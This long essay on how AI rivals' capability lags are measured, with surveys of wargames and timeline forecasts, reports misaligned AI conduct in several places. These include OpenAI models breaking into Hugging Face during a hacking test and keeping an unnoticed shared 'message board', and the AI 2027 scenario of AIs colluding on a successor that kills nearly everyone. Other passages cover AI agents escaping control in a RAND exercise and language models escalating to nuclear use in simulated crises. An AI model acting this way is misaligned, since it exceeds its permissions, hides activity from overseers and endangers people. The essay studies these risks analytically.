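The best AI model is no longer public. Kaplan's figures include three models that Anthropic hasn't released. The newest, from November, scores 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. By METR's fit, the index rises about 29 points a year, so the public was roughly three months behind. Anthropic's rivals are behind by an unknown amount, because they also have unreleased models. OpenAI disclosed one in November whose loss was well below GPT-6.2 Astra's.

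Three months is a short delay at today's pace, but during an intelligence explosion it could hide years of progress, and a developer would have more reason than it does now to keep its best system to itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research by 15 July. Anthropic hadn't reported this, although both agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low at the time. If a developer and an evaluator with access to its private data can disagree about whether such a threshold has been crossed, a foreign intelligence agency will have even more trouble judging it.

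The public version of the assessment also omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers. METR accepts that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Inspections under MAIM would have the same problem, because the facts that would reassure a rival would also help it catch up.

Anthropic has begun to publish some of its own measurements. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic promises that outside evaluators will check the numbers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories set common limits on pretraining loss. Kaplan objects that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because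 customers don't buy a model for its loss. A weaker overall capability score is harder to fake, since the company would have to sell a worse product or lie.

Deliberate delays may soon distort the record of AI progress as well. In November, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks. If progress seems to slow early next year, outsiders may not be able to tell whether AI became harder to improve or developers chose to wait.

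### From test scores to power over rivals

Even perfect records of test scores would not show how useful the models are. Hong gave six models real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on tasks inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

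Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work. METR gives a similar warning, because its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and need little knowledge of colleagues' earlier work. But a constant gap between the tests and real work matters less than the trend. If horizons on real work stay 33 times shorter than on the tests, and both double every 129 days, real work reaches the same horizon about 21 months later. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would be much better news for a follower worried about a sudden defeat.

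These results measure military power even less directly. The cyber ranges come closest. They show that an attack that used to need skilled people can now cost less than $200, but they don't show how long it would take to prepare that attack against a government that expected it. They also leave out defenders, who could use the same models to find and repair flaws first if they got the models in time.

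## Measurements: how far rivals lag behind the leader

A follower's safety depends partly on how far it lags behind the leader. Researchers can estimate this lag in months from test results. They compare leading companies with one another, American developers with Chinese ones, and closed models with open-weight ones. A closed model, unlike an open-weight one, stays on servers that its developer controls.

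### Looking back and looking ahead

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that it might rival the best American systems. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 checked this by asking how long ago American models were as good as Kimi K3, and how long Chinese developers would need to match the best American model.

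On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Kimi K3 scored between GPT-5.3 Codex, released in early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in early March, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. By extending the trend in Chinese models' scores, scaling01 projected that they would reach the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027. That is 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, with a range of about 9 to 14 months.

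Parity depends on the forward-looking lag, because that is how long the leader has a capability to itself. Most published estimates measure the backward-looking lag, which requires no forecast. These estimates tend to be lowest on the day a follower releases a model, and they grow by three months if the follower then releases nothing for three months.

### Leading companies

In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7. The margin of error is about three points either way, so the two models are tied. Fable 5 came out 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI had set 10 of the 13 record scores since September 2024. Google took the record twice, and OpenAI took it back after 16 and 23 days.

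Other companies were further behind. Moonshot released its best model 4.4 months after the first model to score at least as well. The lag was 4.9 months for Alibaba, 5.3 for Google, 5.9 for Meta, and 6.2 for xAI and DeepSeek. The figure for Google is probably too high, because its best-scoring model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, belongs to a line of smaller models. Meta and xAI were no closer to the frontier than the best Chinese companies, so the American lead over China came mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic.

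### American and Chinese developers

Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Its scores also show how long particular American records lasted before a Chinese model matched them. This forward-looking lag can be known only once the Chinese model has caught up.

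| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 7.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |

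The waits were longest for models from the middle of 2025 and have been somewhat shorter since. But the table leaves out records that no Chinese model had matched by mid-August, including GPT-5.4 Pro's from March, and the waits for those could be long. The scores are also imprecise. Kimi K3's 90 per cent confidence interval is five points wide, which is more than four months of progress at the current pace.

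The news since then is less favourable to China. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Ahmed blamed export controls, chip technology that is still maturing, and a crackdown on copying from American models.

Whether a lag of seven or nine months is dangerous depends on the attack. A leader might need only weeks to prepare a cyberattack, much less than the lag, but would probably need years to build and deploy new submarine sensors.

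Many reports give the gap as a percentage instead. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October.

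Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses ratings from the Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), the best American model had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese one fewer than 1,000. By March 2026 the American lead was 2.7 per cent, and six companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, were within 25 points of each other, according to a summary by the United Nations University. People prefer the stronger model's answer about 85 per cent of the time when it leads by 300 points, and about 54 per cent of the time when it leads by 25.

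This convergence is real, but it only shows that models are getting closer in how much people like their answers to everyday questions. The percentage gap also depends on where the rating scale starts. Ratings of 1,500 and 1,460 differ by 2.7 per cent, and adding 1,000 points to both would cut the difference to 1.6 per cent without changing either model. A percentage gap in ratings also can't be compared with the time an attack takes.

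### Why estimates for the same model differ

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and judged its coding ability to be between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched it with GPT-5.4, using a popular ranking called the Artificial Analysis index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking.

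| Estimate | What it covers | Comparable American model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding | Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 2 or less |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
| CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| Epoch AI's scores | Overall | Gemini 3 Pro | about 7 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to tasks for AI agents and short coding problems, where scaling01 thinks developers can easily train for higher scores. Epoch AI and CAISI instead estimate each test's difficulty from the results. The choice of index can reverse a forecast. When scaling01 extended the trends, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never did on Epoch AI's.

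Developers can also tune their models to public tests, or train on the questions by accident. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was about two months behind when it came out in April, according to the results DeepSeek chose to publish. CAISI (2026) put the lag at eight months, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished. Epoch AI's scores show a similar lag of 8.5 months, which makes it less likely that CAISI's estimate reflects an American agency's bias toward finding an American lead.

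GLM-5.2 also trailed GPT-5.5 by more on an unpublished test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs from one programming language into another, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Tuning for public tests probably explains part of the difference, though PortBench may simply be harder and therefore separate the models more clearly.

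A developer's published results can leave out areas where its model lags far behind. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests, none of which covered hacking. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models turned about 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker wanted, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

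### Open-weight models

The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. It describes the gap as widening slightly, since the previous estimate, in October 2025, was three months.

Open models will probably take longer than four months to match today's leaders. The frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months. Epoch AI itself compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

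The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. In hacking, the best open-weight model this October, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In August, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

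A model that is half a year behind can still do serious damage. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat a small simulated network. Kimi K3 later completed an attack on the same network, though in only one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. But Kimi K3 was due for open release less than four months after Mythos Preview's announcement, and users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI later found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

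### Two proofs on the same day

Nobody can tune a model to the answer of an unsolved problem, so new discoveries are a useful check on test scores. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The question was whether some easily defined quantities, such as the permanent of a matrix, take an impractical number of additions and multiplications to compute.

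The two proofs are good evidence that both companies had systems capable of first-rate mathematics by late November, but weak evidence that they reached that level at the same time. If the companies had worked independently, and each was equally likely to finish on any day in a three-month period, the chance of both finishing on the same day would have been about one in ninety. One company's announcement, or news that it was coming, probably prompted the other to publish, and either could have had its proof for weeks.

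A tie on one problem also doesn't show which company could solve a harder one, or how much computing power each used. Since both companies are American, the tie doesn't measure how far China lags.

### How followers catch up

Followers learn a great deal from published research, and even an unpublished success shows them which goals are achievable. Staff who change employers take unpublished know-how with them. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal says that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. Many of the people who could narrow the gap therefore work for the country that is ahead.

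A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation) or have the stronger model grade the weaker model's work. Anthropic has repeatedly said it traced such copying to Chinese laboratories. Nobody outside those laboratories knows how much it helped. scaling01 found that from about autumn 2025 Chinese companies improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having fewer chips. Distillation could explain this, but so could tuning to the tests or the fact that following is easier than leading. scaling01 also looked at only the two fastest Chinese companies.

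Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score six months later. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, six months of progress would cut the computing power needed by a factor of about two and a half. Distillation may account for some of the remaining difference.

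The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking. This is plausible because American companies' safeguards block many requests for help with attacks, which leaves less to copy. If so, distillation narrows the gap least in hacking, which is one of the most important abilities in a conflict.

A rival that stole a model's weights, its trained parameters, would eliminate its lag behind that model. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes, which a thief could send over a one-gigabit connection in about six hours. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and would start to fall behind again as soon as the victim finished its next one.

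Last summer, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was not the kind of theft discussed above, but it reflects badly on OpenAI's internal controls. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the models OpenAI was training had shared what amounted to a message board for months, and the company noticed only after the break-in. A company that misses this could also miss a careful spy, although monitoring its own models and keeping intruders out are different tasks.

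Open releases help the actors furthest behind, which narrows the spread among followers but doesn't slow the leader. Once Moonshot or Z.ai publishes a model, any country or company with enough chips can reach the same level. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

### What keeps the leader ahead

According to Segal, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in AI clusters in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. Parrack's 2026 estimate of the ratio was about nine to one. The two estimates may count different chips, so they don't prove that the American share has grown. But Epoch AI reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies, most of which are American, has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in 2023.

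Test scores don't capture much of this advantage. If two countries had equally good models but one had five times as many chips, it could run about five times as many copies, and so search for software flaws or do AI research on a larger scale. The United States uses export controls to try to preserve that difference by keeping the best chips out of China. Segal adds that if advanced AI keeps needing enormous resources and learns to improve itself, smaller AI powers such as India, Japan and the European Union will never catch up.

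The leader may also withhold its best model from the public. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its announcement. The public got a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, three and a half months after employees got access. If scaling01's trend holds, Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December, 8.6 months after the announcement but ten months after employees began using it. The February version may not have been as capable as the announced one. Followers may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety tests before release, which would make their hidden lead larger.

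Rivals can't distill a hidden model, but its owner can use it for research. The model can therefore speed up the leader's progress without speeding up anyone else's, like the engine in Kokotajlo's example of the two cars. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's scores have been rising by 25 points a year, compared with about 14 for both OpenAI and Moonshot. At those rates, Anthropic's lead over Moonshot would grow by about 11 points a year. But excluding one model, Mythos Preview, lowers Anthropic's rate to 18 points a year.

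### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out a day apart in April 2026. CAISI scored them at 1,260 and 800, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, and judged that DeepSeek was eight months behind. If both sides began to progress twice as fast and the lag stayed at eight months, the 460-point gap would roughly double.

| | Recent pace | Twice as fast |
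|---|---|---|
| Lag | 8 months | 8 months |
| Leader's advantage in points | 460 | 920 |
| Leader's odds of success compared with the follower's | 14 times | 200 times |
| Leader's success on tasks the follower completes 50% of the time | 93% | 99.5% |
| Leader's success on tasks the follower completes 1% of the time | 12% | 67% |

The leader gains little from the faster pace on the easier tasks, where it already succeeds nearly every time, but on the hardest ones it goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. If those tasks include breaking into a well-defended network, the leader has gained a usable weapon while the follower still has almost nothing, even though the lag hasn't changed. A ranking based mostly on easy tasks might show the follower catching up.

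A milder version of this has already happened. Epoch AI found that the frontier advanced by 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 afterwards. A seven-month lag therefore meant a gap of 3.5 points in early 2024 and means a gap of about 8 points now.

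## Wargames, surveys and forecasts

Test scores can show that one side is pulling ahead, but not how the other side would respond. To explore this, researchers have put officials, and more recently language models, into simulated crises. They have also asked experts how quickly they expect AI to advance.

### American officials in an invented crisis

RAND has run hundreds of simulated crises over advanced AI, according to its page *"Day After" AGI Games*. In the standard format, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and recommend a response. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they recommend another.

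One scenario, Two Moonshots, closely resembles the situation described in the argument for instability. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. In the first turn, players learn that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company announces that it has already crossed what it regards as the threshold for AGI and asks the government for help.

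Players had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to check them quickly. Their advice depended on whether they thought reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about unsafe AI were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

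Another *Infinite Potential* report, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), covers four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Fifty people took part: 17 current or former government officials, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the scenario, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible.

If China was behind the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If AI agents had escaped human control, players wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They didn't think the United States could do both. They leaned towards more aggressive responses because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. A week later in the scenario, they learn that AI agents were responsible, so a government that had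 spent the week mobilising against China would then need its help.

Rich Girven of RAND, writing after 52 runs of nine scenarios, described the goal of these exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's notetakers record which questions players argue about and what capabilities and plans they wish they had. The exercises don't show how often officials would race, sabotage or cooperate. Nobody plays the Chinese government, so the players never find out how it would react. In one of the Robot Insurgency groups, 11 of the 12 players were analysts.

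*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior serving officials playing cabinet members. The scenario began with criminals exploiting a government-backed AI model, so the sessions tested crisis management more than rivalry between states.

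### A game with rival teams

Players in Intelligence Rising compete in teams, usually four, that represent technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. Avin, Fox and Saeri (2024) draw on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

Companies in the game generally ended up racing. They emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI" (the game's term). Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the designers have grown more worried about this over time. Teams also made agreements and then broke them. Even so, games often ended with more than one winner.

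The races are weak evidence, because the designers built the game around a race and partly intended it to teach players about catastrophic risks. Avin and colleagues also rely on the experience of the people who ran the games, whose expectations may have influenced how they went. The attacks by trailing governments are a little more informative, since a team that falls behind could also negotiate or give up. The frequent shared victories are perhaps the most interesting result, because a race doesn't obviously favour them.

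### Language models as heads of state

Language models can play many more games than busy officials can, and they write down their reasons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

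Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played a copy of itself. The table shows in how many of those appearances it went at least this far.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised launches. Both times, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an action near the top of the escalation ladder. Claude's record of no all-out wars in 14 games is only limited reassurance, because a player with a 15 per cent chance of starting one in each game would match that record about a tenth of the time.

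Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when losing badly. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. This is a problem for MAIM's escalation ladder, which relies on the target backing down.

Twelve of the games had a deadline, a fixed turn after which the result was final. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline and in one of its six games without. Payne can't be sure that the deadline caused the difference, because games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes. A country that expects its rival's AI to settle their contest permanently also faces a kind of deadline, although it would not know the date.

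One objection is that the models were playing a part. They faced no real losses, and their training data contain many thrillers and books on nuclear strategy. The game also cast one of the leaders as a risk-taker. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against how people reason. According to Payne, a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded.

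Lamparth also helped to run a game with human players. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024) describes a simulated crisis over Taiwan in which players from government, the military, industry and academia had to decide how to use a new AI tool. A language model's tendency to escalate could matter in such a crisis even if people make the final decision, because they may rely on its advice.

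The models' behaviour is more direct evidence on Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's question of how AIs would treat each other. But the three models in Payne's games are already several generations old, and a model told to play a president may behave differently from one pursuing its own goals.

### What AI researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 300 of them answered questions about what would happen once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

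| What might happen | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress becomes dramatically faster, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| AI becomes vastly better than humans | 10% | 60% |

Respondents also considered the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could cause an intelligence explosion, making technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

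The typical researcher expected a great acceleration eventually, but probably not within two years. A one in five chance of a tenfold acceleration in that time is still high for a government whose defences take years to build. People who are good at building AI may not be good at predicting how quickly factories and laboratories would use it.

Researchers' answers about explosive progress had barely changed since the first survey in the series, in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported that survey's results, described such progress as "possible but improbable". Researchers' estimates of timing changed much more. In 2016, they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at everything within 45 years, or by about 2061. The date for even odds was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later.

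More than a decade ago, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts and warned in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that predictions of AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when one asks. The 2023 answer was 24 years away. It looks as if many researchers had no real way of estimating the date and gave a distant one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting at which experts disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive, though several noted that forecast timelines had been getting shorter. Panellists also warned against treating competition with China as a simple, symmetrical race, which is how most wargames and formal models treat it.

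### The forecasts of November 2026

Some of the shortest timelines now come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They use the term for AI so capable that, roughly, a company would rather rely on it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

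Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had until then given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In August, the AI Futures Project had reported that its timelines had hardly changed and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

The group changed its mind because of METR's study of Anthropic. If AI alone has already made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast, Anthropic has reached that speedup five months earlier than even the group's own dramatic scenario, *AI 2027*, projected.

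The forecast therefore depends heavily on METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If AI caused only half, the figure would be about 1.45. METR also ruled out growth in training compute as an explanation for the change of pace, but the public report omits the evidence for that, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

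Others have brought their dates forward. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Paul Christiano, who made the best-known case for a slow takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain.

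Several of these people were reacting to the same METR report, so their forecasts are not independent evidence of a growing consensus. If the report's estimate is wrong, their forecasts will tend to be wrong too.

### How *AI 2027* treats rivals and sabotage

The group used *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, for comparison. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) drew on wargames, trends and expert comments, and wrote the scenario one period at a time without deciding the ending in advance.

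In the story, China's leading developer in 2026 is about six months behind OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, which narrows the gap. The American president responds by ordering cyberattacks on the Chinese project, but they do little damage because China has moved much of its computing power to a fortified site cut off from outside networks. As AI makes research tens of times faster, officials in Washington consider bombing Chinese data centres and officials in Beijing consider moving against Taiwan, but neither government does so.

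In both endings, the American and Chinese AIs end the rivalry by making a deal. If the race continues, they design a common successor that both governments expect to keep the peace. The successor actually serves the goals of the AIs that built it, and it later kills nearly everyone. This is the merger that Dai described in 2008, with humanity left out. In the more hopeful ending, the United States slows down long enough to make its AI safe, and that AI then negotiates with an unsafe Chinese one. So even forecasters who expect an extremely fast takeoff didn't think a preventive strike was the most likely way for a multipolar world to end.

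Some of the background in *AI 2027* has held up well. In mid-2026, Chinese models lagged by close to the six months given in the scenario. But *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are now level. The theft of the model and the sabotage are set in 2027, so nobody can check them yet.

A scenario can show how events might fit together, but small changes can produce a different outcome. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* keeps the dates of an earlier scenario but changes two main assumptions and several minor ones, and the story unfolds very differently. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the same group, describes the American and Chinese governments agreeing to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this a recommendation rather than a prediction, but considers it plausible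 enough to aim for.

### The record of earlier forecasts

Kokotajlo has a good reputation as a forecaster, mainly because of his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Scott Alexander, who wrote that description, also helped write *AI 2027*. People remember the essay because it turned out well, and many less accurate forecasts from 2021 are harder to find.

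The group's dates have also moved in both directions. When *AI 2027* came out, the group considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, although its members' median dates were somewhat later. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding, an easier milestone, was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that median to mid-2028. The November update has since brought the date for AGI forward to 2027.

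It is sensible to change a forecast in response to new evidence. But a government that had planned around the late-2025 dates would have lost a year or more of preparation time over the next twelve months. A government that relies on the new dates might take risks it will regret if those dates slip again.

Forecasters have made far fewer numerical estimates of conflict between states. Delaney's estimate for MAIM is one of the few. Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate for a war over AI, and no measurements like METR's to correct a bad guess.

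### Belief in a lasting advantage

The exercises, the simulated crises and RAND's policy analysis all suggest that the danger is greatest when leaders believe that whoever comes first will stay ahead and that little time is left. Burdette and Demelash reached this conclusion about preventive attacks by analysing leaders' incentives. In Two Moonshots, players who believed in a first-mover advantage gave the most aggressive advice. In Intelligence Rising, some trailing governments attacked before the leader could deploy its AI. In the simulated crises, GPT-5.2 became far more violent when it faced defeat by a fixed deadline.

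The newsletter Import AI concludes from Burdette and Demelash's work that explaining to political leaders how powerful AGI could be may make an attack more likely. But if leaders find out late, they will have even less time to think. The November forecasts make this dilemma harder to avoid, because a follower that sees AI predicted to surpass the best researchers next year has reason to think it has little time left.

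The agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it seems, because they influence one another. *AI 2027* drew on wargames, the designers of wargames have read many of the same arguments about AI races, and language models have trained on all of this material. Players in one exercise may be repeating what they learned from another.

Wargame players face no real risks from their choices, unlike the officials who decided against attacking China's nuclear plants in the 1960s. Wargames therefore probably exaggerate how willing governments are to attack. They could also underestimate it, because no exercise can reproduce weeks of fear and exhaustion, or the pressure on a leader who believes the country is about to lose its independence for good.
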